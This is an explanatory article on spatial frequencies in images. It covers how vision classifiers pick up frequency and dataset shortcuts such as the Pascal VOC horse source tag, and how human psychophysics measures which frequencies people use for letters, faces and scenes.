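# Spatial frequency and shortcuts in vision models compared with human vision

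## What are spatial frequencies and shortcuts?

Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image, as the number of light-dark cycles in a given width. Low frequencies make up the coarse structure, such as the broad areas of sky and ground in a landscape, and high frequencies make up fine detail, such as blades of grass. Vision scientists use the measure to describe what people can see and what they need to recognise things. Machine-learning researchers apply it to vision models, which are programs (today mostly neural networks) that assign a label such as "horse" to a photograph. A person and a model can give the same photograph the same label while depending on different frequencies. A model may also depend on a shortcut, which is a detail that just happened to accompany the label in the pictures it learned from.

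### An image as a sum of gratings

A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Four properties fix it completely. Its frequency is the number of cycles across the picture, its orientation is the direction in which the stripes run, its amplitude is how far the brightness swings above and below the average, and its phase is where along the wave the pattern starts, which decides where the light stripes fall. With x and y running from 0 to 1 across the width and height of the picture, the brightness of a grating is

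A · cos(2π(ux + vy) + φ)

where A is the amplitude, φ the phase, and u and v the numbers of cycles counted horizontally and vertically. A teaching page by Brayer shows a grating with 4 horizontal and 16 vertical cycles. Its overall frequency is √(4² + 16²), about 16.5 cycles per image, and its stripes lie about 14 degrees off the horizontal.

Any greyscale image is a sum of such gratings plus a constant for its average brightness. (A colour image is three such sums, one for each colour channel.) The Fourier transform finds the amplitude and phase of every grating in the sum, and the inverse transform adds the gratings back together to recover the original image exactly. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, gives the example of a row of 18 pixels, which the amplitudes of 9 sine and 9 cosine waves describe as completely as the 18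 brightness values do.

Each grating covers the whole picture, so no single one corresponds to a horse or a tree. Objects appear because many gratings reinforce one another in some places and cancel in others, and the phases determine where that happens. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, demonstrated this by computing the Fourier transforms of two photographs and building two new images, each with the phases of one photograph and the amplitudes of the other. Each new image looked like the photograph that had supplied its phases. Part of the reason is that the phases encode position, so sliding a picture sideways changes them but leaves every amplitude the same.

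The rule has exceptions. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) observed in *Phase in Speech and Pictures* that if all the gratings in an image peak at the same point, the phases encode only that point's position. Highly repetitive patterns are a more practical exception. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* reports phase-amplitude swaps on artificial patterns. The phases carried the structure of mirror-symmetric patterns, but the amplitudes increasingly carried the structure as the same strip repeated more often along one axis. A brick wall is more like these repeating patterns than a street scene is.

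### Low frequency is not the same as shape

The outline of a shape depends on high spatial frequencies as well as low ones, although discussions of vision models often equate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture. An outline is an abrupt change of brightness, and a sum of gratings can only produce an abrupt change if it includes high frequencies. For example, a pattern of four black bars on white, with gaps as wide as the bars, contains a grating at 4 cycles per image. It also contains gratings at 12, 20 and 28 cycles and so on, with one third, one fifth and one seventh of the first one's amplitude. Without these higher frequencies, the bars remain visible but their edges become soft ramps.

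Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues set every amplitude in a photograph to the same value and kept the phases. Photographs have weak high frequencies, so this boosts them relative to the low ones. The result looks like a noisy picture of edges in which the objects generally stay recognisable. Kauffmann, Ramanoël and Peyrin (2014), in *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception*, associate low frequencies with the global shape of a scene and high frequencies with the edges and borders of objects, but they caution that both may convey global information. Texture can also be coarse. The stripes of a zebra that fills the frame, for example, are a texture of only a few cycles per image. Dividing a picture into shape and texture is different from dividing it into low and high frequencies, and a result about one division does not carry over to the other without further evidence.

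### Cycles per image, cycles per degree and octaves

Cycles per image is the number of cycles across the whole picture, whatever its size on the screen. Cycles per degree is the number of cycles in one degree of the viewer's visual field, roughly the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. To convert, divide the cycles per image by the width of the picture in degrees. A grating with 28 cycles across the image has 28/3 = 9.3 cycles per degree when the picture spans 3 degrees, and 28/10 = 2.8 when it spans 10. Stepping back from a picture therefore raises every frequency in cycles per degree but doesn't change the cycles per image.

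The distinction matters when comparing models with humans because a model has no viewing distance. Its input is a grid of pixels, so its spatial frequencies can be measured only in cycles per image or cycles per pixel, whereas the limits of the human eye are measured in cycles per degree. A grating needs at least two pixels per cycle, so an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for image classifiers, can hold at most 112 cycles across its width.

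An octave is a doubling of frequency, and the number of octaves between two frequencies is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. The range from 28 to 56 cycles per image is one octave, and by one method of measurement it is about the band people use to recognise objects in photographs. Octaves widen as frequency rises, so the top octave of a 224-pixel picture, from 56 to 112 cycles per image, contains three quarters of all the gratings up to 112 cycles.

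### Filters, blur and the spectrum of natural images

A spatial frequency filter multiplies the amplitude of each grating by a factor that depends on the grating's frequency. A low-pass filter keeps low frequencies and suppresses high ones, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter does the reverse, leaving mainly faint edges and fine texture. A band-pass filter keeps only the frequencies between two limits.

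Gaussian blur is the most familiar low-pass filter. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ pixels. The factor by which it multiplies a grating of frequency f, its transfer function, is

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²), with f in cycles per pixel.

A blur of σ = 1 pixel halves the amplitude where H(f) = 1/2. This gives 2π²f² = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so f ≈ 0.187 cycles per pixel, or about 42 cycles per image in a picture 224 pixels wide. The amplitude falls gradually as frequency rises, with 73% remaining at 28 cycles per image, 29% at 56 and less than 1% at 112. Doubling σ lowers the halfway point to 21 cycles per image, and applying the one-pixel blur to a 448-pixel picture raises it to 84, so the halfway point in cycles per image depends on both σ and the width of the picture.

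What a filter removes also depends on what the picture contained. Field digitised six photographs of natural scenes without buildings or roads and found that amplitude fell roughly in proportion to 1/f, so doubling the frequency halved the amplitude. Power is the square of amplitude, so it falls as 1/f². The number of gratings at a given frequency, over all orientations, grows in proportion to f, so the energy in an octave is the integral of (1/f²) · 2πf from f to 2f. This equals 2π ln 2 wherever the octave starts. Natural images therefore have roughly equal energy in every octave, as Field notes we would expect if scenes looked statistically alike from near and far.

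The 1/f law is a rough average, and Field himself noted a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with a slope of −1. Redies, Bartho and colleagues (2025), in *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research*, give a range of −0.8 to −1.5 for natural scenes, with a peak at −1.2. They also warn that the slope depends on the fitting procedure, such as which frequencies a laboratory leaves out. The slope also varies with subject matter. *Image statistics substantiate Gaudí's naturalistic design principles* (2025) reports average slopes of −1.01 for natural scenes and −1.55 for contemporary buildings, which have relatively less fine detail.

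When an experiment adds noise of equal strength at all frequencies, the fine detail of a photograph disappears at much lower noise levels than the coarse structure, because under a 1/f law the photograph's amplitude at 56 cycles per image is only an eighth of its amplitude at 7. If two categories of picture differ in their typical spectrum, that difference is a clue to the label, whether or not it has anything to do with the objects.

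### Shortcuts

A vision model learns from labelled images, but the labels don't specify which property of the images it should use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those in the real world.

A well-known example of a shortcut comes from the horse photographs in Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 labelled images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a small printed credit near the edge of the picture, and the other categories did not. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to a classifier's decisions. For certain horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted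 the corner with the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" response, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

The classifier that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of local image patches. Retellings tend to blur this detail. For example, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) refers to "models" that rely on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues also adapted a deep neural network to the same photographs. It responded to the horse and rider, and its decision hardly changed when the tag was removed. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, recognising them partly by the padding at the image borders, which was mostly plain blue in those pictures. One model can therefore rely on a shortcut in a dataset that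 another model trained on the same images does not use.

Ordinary test scores had revealed neither habit because researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test pictures, so both parts come from the same distribution. In such an in-distribution test, a fifth of the horses still have the tag, and a rule that relies on it still earns points. An out-of-distribution test uses pictures that differ systematically from the training set. In a toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network had to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed. It had learned to use location, although shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures, as would counting white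 pixels, since the moons were smaller. Its success on new pictures with the same arrangement distinguishes a shortcut from ordinary overfitting, where the learned rule already fails on new pictures from the same distribution.

Wang and colleagues test models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their in-distribution test is a second set of photographs gathered by the same protocol, and their out-of-distribution tests are sketches, cartoons, paintings and artificially corrupted photographs. Such a test exposes a shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the label. New pictures of horses in snow would overstate the Fisher-vector classifier's ability as much as the old ones did if they still had the tag in the corner. A person can spot a tag by looking through the pictures, but visual inspection is of little help when the cue is a small set of frequencies,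 called a frequency shortcut.

### How to find out which frequencies an observer uses

Analysing images alone cannot show which information a person or model uses from them. In *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization*, a classifier that received only Fourier amplitudes distinguished disturbing photographs from neutral ones with 70 to 75% accuracy, but people who briefly saw the same kinds of pictures got very little from the amplitudes alone. Researchers therefore alter images and observe the response, which they do in four main ways.

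The most direct way to test which spatial frequencies an observer relies on is to filter out one band, or keep only that band, and measure how far accuracy drops. Another method, critical-band masking, adds noise in one band to the intact image and measures how much noise the observer can tolerate and still recognize the image. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces recognition, the observer depends on that band or is at least vulnerable to noise there. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) applies critical-band masking to both people and neural networks.

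The third way uses a plain grating instead of objects. The experimenter lowers the grating's contrast until the viewer can no longer detect it. The inverse of that threshold contrast, plotted against spatial frequency, is the contrast sensitivity function.

The fourth works only for models, because it requires access to their internal calculations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone has computed so as to make a particular model answer wrongly. The fast gradient sign method, which Wang and colleagues use, works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's error L, and then moves every pixel by the same small step ε in the harmful direction:

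x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Their setting of ε = 4/255 limits the change in each pixel value to at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation is the altered image x′ minus the original image x, and its Fourier transform shows the frequencies at which the model is easiest to mislead.

These methods can give different results, even for a single observer. If two bands hold the same information, removing either one does not lower accuracy, even if the observer normally uses both. Keeping only one band can show that it is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Noise in a band the observer never needed can still lower accuracy by triggering responses that compete with the right one. A viewer may easily detect a grating but get no help from that frequency when naming an animal. An adversarial perturbation shows the directions in which a model's output is most sensitive to small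 changes, but ordinary photographs may contain hardly any structure of that kind. Filtered and noisy pictures also usually look unlike anything in a model's training set, so a fall in accuracy can reflect unfamiliarity as well as the loss of a band the model relied on.

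## Which spatial frequencies do people use?

People cannot use frequencies that they cannot see, so vision scientists begin by measuring the faintest grating a person can detect. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) displayed gratings on a cathode-ray screen and, acting as their own subjects, adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely visible. They defined contrast as the brightest value minus the darkest, divided by twice the average, so a blank screen has a contrast of 0 and stripes that go down to black have a contrast of 1. For a grating 2 degrees wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell for both coarser and finer stripes. Plotted against spatial frequency, sensitivity forms a hump-shaped curve called the human contrast sensitivity function. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical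 measurements of low-level vision* (2025) places the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree.

The curve changes with the conditions. When Campbell and Robson widened the patch to 10 degrees, their sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree rose substantially. When they made the screen ten thousand times dimmer, the whole curve dropped and moved towards lower frequencies.

### Separate channels for separate frequencies

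Campbell and Robson also tested hard-edged bars, which are the sum of smooth stripes at the bars' own frequency, called the fundamental, and weaker, finer stripes. The fundamental's amplitude is 4/π (about 1.273) times that of the bars. If only the fundamental affects detection, people should need 1.273 times as much contrast to detect smooth stripes as to detect bars. Campbell's own ratio was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025. This prediction held at frequencies down to about 0.8 cycles per degree, and at the limit of visibility the bars looked just like smooth stripes.

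To find out when the hard edges become visible, they alternated the screen between bars and smooth stripes with the same fundamental frequency, and raised the contrast of both until they noticed the change. They noticed it when the component at three times the fundamental frequency reached the contrast at which it would have been visible alone. For bars at 8 cycles per degree, that component lies at 24 cycles per degree, where human sensitivity is poor, so the contrast had to be about 40 times the level needed to detect the bars.

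These results did not fit a model in which the whole visual system acts as a single filter, followed by a detector that responds to the highest peak in the filtered pattern. In that model, the finer components should have influenced detection more than they did. Campbell and Robson therefore proposed a set of independent detectors, which vision scientists call channels, each responding to a limited range of frequencies. On this view, the contrast sensitivity function is the outer envelope of many narrower curves. The experiments could not determine precisely how wide each channel is.

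### A brief look favours low frequencies

Legge (1978), in *Sustained and Transient Mechanisms in Human Vision*, measured how sensitivity depends on viewing time. Two practised subjects tried to detect gratings of six spatial frequencies, from 0.375 to 12 cycles per degree, shown for between 18 milliseconds and 3 seconds. On each trial the grating appeared in one of two intervals, and the subject had to say which. For the two coarsest gratings, viewing for longer than about 100 milliseconds did not improve sensitivity further. For gratings of 1.5 cycles per degree and above, the contrast subjects needed kept falling until viewing time reached about 1 second.

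According to Legge's fitted lines, lengthening the exposure from 100 milliseconds to 1 second makes a person about 2.5 times as sensitive to a grating of 12 cycles per degree, but only about 7% more sensitive to one of 0.375 cycles per degree. The peak of the contrast sensitivity function therefore moves to higher frequencies as the exposure gets longer. Legge attributed the difference to transient mechanisms, which respond when a pattern appears or disappears and dominate at low frequencies, and sustained mechanisms, which keep responding while the pattern is there.

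The evidence before Legge was mixed. Spitzberg and Richards had found that cutting the exposure from 1,000 to 20 milliseconds only doubled the contrast needed to detect a grating below 0.5 cycles per degree, but raised it tenfold at 10 cycles per degree. Tulunay-Keesey and Jones had found that the effect of exposure did not differ significantly between frequencies, but their coarsest grating was 1.5 cycles per degree, which Legge thought might be too fine to reveal the transient mechanisms.

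Kelly (1979) found a similar shift with movement. He cancelled the effect of the viewer's own eye movements and drifted gratings across the retina at constant speeds. At speeds like the eye's natural drift, the measured curve matched the ordinary contrast sensitivity function. At higher speeds, it kept its shape but moved towards lower frequencies. This supports the general point that rapid change favours coarse patterns, but Kelly varied speed, not exposure time. The direct evidence on short presentations comes from Legge.

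### Critical-band masking, from tones to letters

Vision scientists borrowed critical-band masking from hearing research to study recognition. Harvey Fletcher had developed the method to find the filters through which people hear tones. A listener tries to hear a pure tone through a band of noise around its pitch. Widening the band makes the tone harder to hear, but only up to a certain width. Noise beyond that width has no effect because it falls outside the filter the listener is using.

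Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, applied the same logic to letters. Suppose the noise contains all spatial frequencies up to a cut-off c, at equal strength. The energy that a letter needs for a reader to identify it (its squared contrast, added up over its area) is then roughly

E(c) = E₀ + k ∫₀ᶜ G(f) df

where E₀ is the energy needed without noise, G(f) is the share of noise at frequency f that gets through the reader's filter, and k depends on the strength of the noise. Raising the cut-off slightly adds only noise at frequency c, so the slope of E at that point is proportional to G(c). Measuring the threshold at a series of cut-offs therefore traces out the filter. Noise that contains only the frequencies above a cut-off gives a second estimate from the other side.

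Solomon and Pelli found identical filters for identifying letters and for detecting gratings, and concluded that a single channel limits how well people identify letters of a given size. Majaj, Pelli and colleagues (2002) extended the measurements to several fonts, alphabets and sizes and found a channel 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves wide. Later papers give different widths for the letter channel, one octave in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* and about two in Chung, Legge and Tjan's *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (2002). Both figures are within the spread that Majaj and colleagues reported, but whether a model's band is "twice as wide as the human one" depends on which figure is used.

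### The letter channel moves with letter size

Chung, Levi and colleagues (2002), in *Spatial frequency properties of letter identification in amblyopia*, describe studies that found that the number of cycles per letter readers use depends on the letter's size. Earlier, Parish and Sperling (1991), in *Object Spatial Frequencies, Retinal Spatial Frequencies, Noise*, and Solomon and Pelli had proposed that this number was the same for letters of all sizes.

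*Letter identification is not scale invariant!* describes masking experiments with several fonts and alphabets, including Chinese characters, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees. Enlarging a letter makes its strokes coarser in proportion to its size, but the channel's frequency in cycles per degree fell only as the 2/3 power of size. Cycles per letter, which is this frequency multiplied by letter size, therefore grows as the 1/3 power of size, so an eightfold increase in size should double the cycles per letter that readers use. Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters*, quote figures from Majaj and colleagues that fit this rule well, with 1.7 cycles per letter at 0.16 degrees and 7.7 at 16 degrees. For this hundredfold increase in size, the rule predicts a 4.6-fold increase in cycles per letter, and the quoted figures give a 4.5-fold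 increase.

### What the letters offer and what readers use

A band can matter most because letters differ most from one another there, or because people are especially good at using it. Parish and Sperling designed their experiment to separate these two explanations. Researchers usually do this by comparing people with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible guess from the information in the noisy image. A person's efficiency is the energy the ideal observer needs divided by the energy the person needs. If a person and the ideal observer both do better in one band by the same factor, the advantage comes from the differences between letters in that band.

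Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, summarise the earlier studies, including Parish and Sperling's, as showing that every band contains information that distinguishes letters and that people use all bands about equally efficiently. This makes it rather puzzling that masking finds a narrow channel.

Chung, Legge and Tjan offered an explanation that needs no special channel for letters. They gave an ideal observer internal noise that was strongest at the frequencies where human contrast sensitivity is lowest. The observer then relied most on nearly the same frequencies as human readers, with a similar bandwidth. Its preferred band depended only on which frequencies distinguish letters and how well people see each frequency.

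The same reasoning explains why the band moves with letter size. Three cycles per letter is about 19 cycles per degree when the letter is 0.16 degrees wide. That is far above the peak of the contrast sensitivity function, so people are more sensitive to lower frequencies. When the letter is 16 degrees wide, three cycles per letter is 0.19 cycles per degree, which is far below the peak, so people are more sensitive to higher frequencies.

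The result is similar for words. In *The processing of spatial frequencies through time in visual word recognition*, Bertrand Pilon and Arguin (2024) showed filtered words to 16 adults for 200 milliseconds and adjusted the contrast until participants chose the right word out of four about half the time.

| Centre of the band (cycles per degree) | Cycles per letter | Contrast needed |
|---|---|---|
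| 1.2 | 1.7 | 18.5% |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 12.4% |
| 4.8 | 7.1 | 13.1% |
| 9.6 | 14.1 | 18.1% |

Readers needed about two thirds as much contrast in the two middle bands as in the outer ones. Bertrand Pilon and Arguin attribute this advantage to the same combination of contrast sensitivity and letter information. The differences between bands were fairly small, and readers could manage with any of the four if the contrast was high enough.

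Majaj and colleagues reported that their readers used the same channel whether the noise was low-pass or high-pass. The explanation by Chung, Legge and Tjan does not obviously cover this result, because an ideal observer, even with human contrast sensitivity, would rely on the high frequencies when noise covered only the low ones. If the result is right, the letter determines the channel and readers cannot choose a better one. Oruc and Landy dispute this, because they found evidence that the band depends on scale but none that the channel is fixed.

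### Noise and filtering give different answers

The estimate also depends on how the experimenter interferes with the letters. *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification* compares three methods. The band was 0.7 octaves wide without noise, 1.1 octaves in white noise (equally strong at all frequencies) and 2.0 octaves in filtered noise, the kind that critical-band masking uses. The centre of the band also differed between methods, and for the largest letters white noise moved it to higher frequencies. A likely reason for the extra width in filtered noise is that people sometimes switch channels to avoid the noise, although the formula for E(c) above assumes that they don't. Switching makes the range they use look wider than it is at any one moment.

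Blurring experiments instead measure the least detail people need to identify a letter. Kwon and Legge report that people can still name one letter out of 26 with 80% accuracy when a low-pass filter removes everything above 0.9 cycles per letter. This cutoff is well below the band that masking experiments find for most letter sizes. At two samples per cycle, 0.9 cycles per letter is roughly a grid of 2 × 2 samples. If each sample could only be black or white, the grid could show at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns, too few to distinguish 26 letters. Readers must therefore also use the shades of grey, and they need higher contrast to do so.

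Changing the spectrum of the letters can also move the channel. Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, used masking on letters blurred to imitate optical faults of the eye, such as defocus. Contrary to their expectation, the change in the letters' spectrum did not predict how far the channel would move.

*Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling* (2026) compares band-pass noise with two kinds of scrambling, which displace parts of the letter. Twenty participants tolerated one kind of scrambling slightly better with their dominant eye (p = 0.042), but showed no such advantage with noise or the other kind of scrambling. One marginal result among three tests is weak evidence that tolerance to noise and tolerance to displacement may depend on different stages of vision.

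### Faces

Keil, Lapedriza and colleagues, in *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition*, summarise earlier human studies as agreeing that people recognise faces using a band centred at about 10 to 15 cycles per face and about two octaves wide. But Kwon and Legge (2011), in *Spatial frequency cutoff requirements for pattern recognition in central and peripheral vision*, found that published estimates vary more widely, from 3 to 16 cycles per face width, compared with 1 to 3 cycles per letter. They suspect that the estimates for faces vary because the studies used different methods, such as different types of filter and faces with or without hair.

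Keil and colleagues tested whether this band is the best for telling faces apart in photographs, even without a human viewer. They took pictures of 20 people, faded out the hair and shoulders, and shrank the images step by step. At each size they calculated how well the pictures of one person separated from those of the others. All three of their statistical measures peaked at about 22 × 22 pixels, or roughly 8 to 10 cycles per face. This is only slightly below the human band, so much of the human preference may come from the faces themselves. But they did not test an ideal observer on the same task as people, so we can't tell from their result how efficiently people use each band.

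### Broad and fine categories

People can also need different frequencies to answer different questions about the same photograph. Psychologists distinguish superordinate categories such as "animal", basic ones such as "bird", and subordinate ones such as "duck". In *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies*, Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017) tested all three levels with pictures of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars. Each picture appeared for 12.5 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 12.5 milliseconds and then a noise pattern. Participants chose between two categories. Some saw unfiltered pictures and others saw pictures with only the low, middle or high frequencies.

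With low frequencies alone, people could tell an animal from a car about as accurately as with the full picture. They were poor at telling birds from non-birds and ducks from pigeons in the low band, and their accuracy rose with frequency. The loss of accuracy was greatest for ducks and pigeons. The pattern was the same when the experimenters added noise to make every task harder, so near-perfect scores on the easy tasks did not cause it. Two simple computer models, which compared image patches with stored examples, showed a similar pattern. Ashtiani and colleagues concluded that the human pattern mainly reflects the information in each band.

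They also describe low frequencies as necessary for the broad categories, but people were still highly accurate at telling animals from cars with the high band alone. The only non-animals were cars, and each participant saw only one kind of animal, so someone who had to tell ducks from cars could compare two very different outlines. The experiment shows that low frequencies are enough when the alternatives look very different, which is often but not always the case for broad categories.

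The "low" band was also not especially low. If the maximum frequency in their filter formula is 150 cycles per image, the most a 300-pixel picture can hold, the low-pass filter passed half the amplitude at about 44 cycles per image. That is in the middle of the band of 28 to 56 cycles per image measured with masking for objects in photographs.

An earlier experiment by Collin and McMullen (2005) gave a different ordering. Participants read a category name and then judged whether a picture matched it. Low frequencies worked best at the basic level, while both broader and finer categories depended more on higher ones. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that reading the name gave basic categories an advantage, since it brings language into a visual task. If so, how participants are asked can change which frequencies are useful, even when the categories stay the same.

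Lieber and colleagues (2023), cited in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found that people use higher spatial frequencies when telling patches of texture apart.

### Why there is no single human band

The masking result for photographs, 28 to 56 cycles per image, comes from people choosing among 16 categories with unlimited time. In a picture 10 degrees wide, these frequencies are close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity. In a picture 3 degrees wide, they start at about 10 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is much lower. Flashing the picture for 20 milliseconds would reduce sensitivity further, by a factor of ten or so if the figures from Spitzberg and Richards carry over. This loss might hardly affect a viewer telling ducks from cars, but it probably would affect one telling ducks from pigeons. A statement about the frequencies people use is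 therefore incomplete without the task, the picture size and the viewing time.

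## Do people see the coarse before the fine?

People can often name a scene after a glimpse too short to take in its details. The coarse-to-fine hypothesis explains this by proposing that the visual system processes low spatial frequencies first and uses the result to guide its processing of high ones. The hypothesis combines three claims that discussions often merge. The arrival claim is that low frequencies reach the brain's visual areas sooner. The use claim is that people base recognition on low frequencies before they turn to high ones. The guidance claim is that the early coarse analysis changes how the brain interprets the detail. Low frequencies could arrive first without people using them first, and people could use them first without this changing how they interpret the detail.

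### A fast pathway and an early guess

Signals from the eye reach the cortex through several pathways. The magnocellular pathway is fast and carries coarse information, while the parvocellular pathway is slower and carries fine detail. Kauffmann and colleagues say this difference in speed is the usual reason for thinking that low frequencies arrive first, but that the timing remains controversial.

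In 2003 the neuroscientist Moshe Bar proposed how the brain might use this head start. In his model, as summarised in *Task and Spatial Frequency Modulations of Object Processing* (Craddock, Martinovic and Müller, 2013), magnocellular signals quickly carry a blurred version of an object to the frontal cortex, which produces a first guess at what the object is. Feedback then reaches the object-recognition areas of the temporal lobe, leaving them fewer stored objects to compare with the incoming detail. For example, a blurred shape on a kitchen counter might suggest a kettle, a jug or a coffee pot, and the brain would only need the detail to distinguish between those three.

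The guess would have to be based on very little information. Craddock and colleagues cite measurements by Fintzi and Mahon in which the frontal route responded most strongly to frequencies between 0.17 and 0.38 cycles per degree. In a picture 10 degrees wide, that is about 2 to 4 cycles across the image.

### Two scenes in one picture

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. Schyns and Oliva used them in *From Blobs to Boundary Edges* (1994) to test the order in which people recognise scenes. One of their hybrids combines the blurred masses of a city with the sharp outlines of a highway. The highway is easy to see up close, but from farther away its outlines become too fine to make out, and the city becomes visible as a result.

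Each hybrid combined frequencies below 2 cycles per degree from one scene with frequencies above 6 from another. Brand and Johnson (2014) describe the procedure in *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures*. A hybrid appeared for 30 or 150 milliseconds, followed by an ordinary photograph, and the viewer indicated whether the two matched. The photograph matched the hybrid's low frequencies on some trials and its high frequencies on others. Viewers were more accurate on low-frequency matches after 30 milliseconds and on high-frequency matches after 150.

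On control trials, viewers saw only the low or only the high frequencies of a scene, and they did well with both, even at 30 milliseconds. So they could extract fine detail from a very brief view, but they relied on it less when the picture also contained a coarse scene.

In a second experiment, Schyns and Oliva showed two hybrids in quick succession. The city appeared in the low frequencies of the first hybrid and the high frequencies of the second, while the highway appeared in the opposite order. A viewer who went from coarse to fine would therefore see a city, and one who went from fine to coarse would see a highway. Viewers chose the coarse-to-fine scene more often, but Kauffmann and colleagues point out that viewers followed the fine-to-coarse order in 29% of the sequences. Schyns and Oliva proposed that a rough view activates knowledge about types of scene, giving a first estimate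 that detail then refines or refutes.

Other researchers split a single scene into six filtered versions and showed them one after another. Kauffmann and colleagues reported that young adults categorised the scene faster when the versions ran from low to high frequencies than from high to low. In *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization*, Wiesmann, Caplette and colleagues (2021) object that people may adapt more easily to the low-to-high order. Comparing two fixed orders also can't show whether people would follow either one if no order were imposed.

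### A few trials can reverse the preference

Viewers may have favoured the coarse scene at 30 milliseconds because the detail in a hybrid registered too late or too weakly, or because they registered both scenes and preferred the coarse one. Oliva and Schyns (1997), in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?*, tested these explanations with priming, where seeing one picture speeds up the response to a related one. Fifteen adults saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds, then a masking pattern for 40 milliseconds, and then an ordinary photograph, which they named aloud as quickly as possible. They were 25 milliseconds faster if the photograph matched the hybrid's low frequencies and 47 milliseconds faster if it matched the high ones. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant.

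Both scenes had therefore registered, but not necessarily at the same moment. Naming took about 700 milliseconds, which left plenty of time for a slightly later signal to have an effect. Oliva and Schyns themselves accept that low frequencies may have a very early perceptual advantage.

Their next experiment changed which frequencies were useful. Twenty-four adults first named six hybrids that had a real scene at one scale and meaningless structure at the other. The scene was in the low frequencies for half of the participants and in the high frequencies for the other half. They then saw, without a break, 12 hybrids with a different real scene at each scale. Participants usually named the scene at the scale they had practised on, 73% of the time after low-frequency practice and 72% after high-frequency practice. All but one reported seeing only one scene in each picture.

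The scene that people failed to notice still affected them. In a further experiment, participants named hybrids by their low frequencies. The analysis included only the 12 participants who had not noticed that the hybrids contained two scenes. They named the next picture 29 milliseconds faster if it showed the scene from the preceding hybrid's high frequencies.

Which frequencies people rely on also depends on the task. Kauffmann and colleagues describe an experiment with hybrid faces in which people used high frequencies to judge whether a face had an expression, but low frequencies to judge which emotion it showed.

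Brand and Johnson found a similar gap between what people can see and what they report. Eight students saw a hybrid for 32 or 150 milliseconds and then judged whether a category name applied to it. They recognised the high-frequency scene better at both durations. But when people in another experiment had to choose one name from a list, they mostly chose the low-frequency scene at both durations. Neither experiment showed the switch to high frequencies at 150 milliseconds found in the 1994 experiment.

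### Which frequencies help at which moment?

Wiesmann and colleagues avoided competing scenes and fixed sequences. They showed 333-millisecond videos to 90 students, 30 in each of three experiments. Each video showed a single greyscale photograph, about 6 degrees wide, with random frequencies fading in and out at random moments. One group had to tell offices, bathrooms, kitchens and bedrooms apart, another had to do the same for mountains, forests, coasts and fields, and the third only had to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes. The program adjusted how much of each photograph it revealed to keep every participant at about 75% correct.

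To find out which frequencies helped and when, they computed a score for each frequency f and moment t:

C(f, t) = Σᵢ zᵢ · Sᵢ(f, t)

Here Sᵢ(f, t) records whether trial i revealed frequency f at moment t. The weights zᵢ are positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, and are standardised to average zero. At 75% correct, each error therefore counts three times as much as each correct answer. The full analysis also normalised and smoothed the records. A high score means people answered correctly more often when that frequency was on the screen at that moment. Wiesmann and colleagues compared the scores with those from 1,000 random shuffles of the answers and found three peaks in each task.

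| Task | First peak | Second peak | Third peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of room? | 20 cycles per image at 42 ms | 32 at 92 ms | 33 at 200 ms |
| Which kind of landscape? | 21 at 42 ms | 11 at 100 ms | 3 at 267 ms |
| Indoors or outdoors? | 12 at 58 ms | 22 at 100 ms | 10 at 167 ms |

The peaks shift from coarse to fine for rooms and from fine to coarse for landscapes. For the indoor-outdoor task, they shift toward fine and then back toward coarse. Wiesmann and colleagues conclude that people use frequencies flexibly, depending on the pictures and the task.

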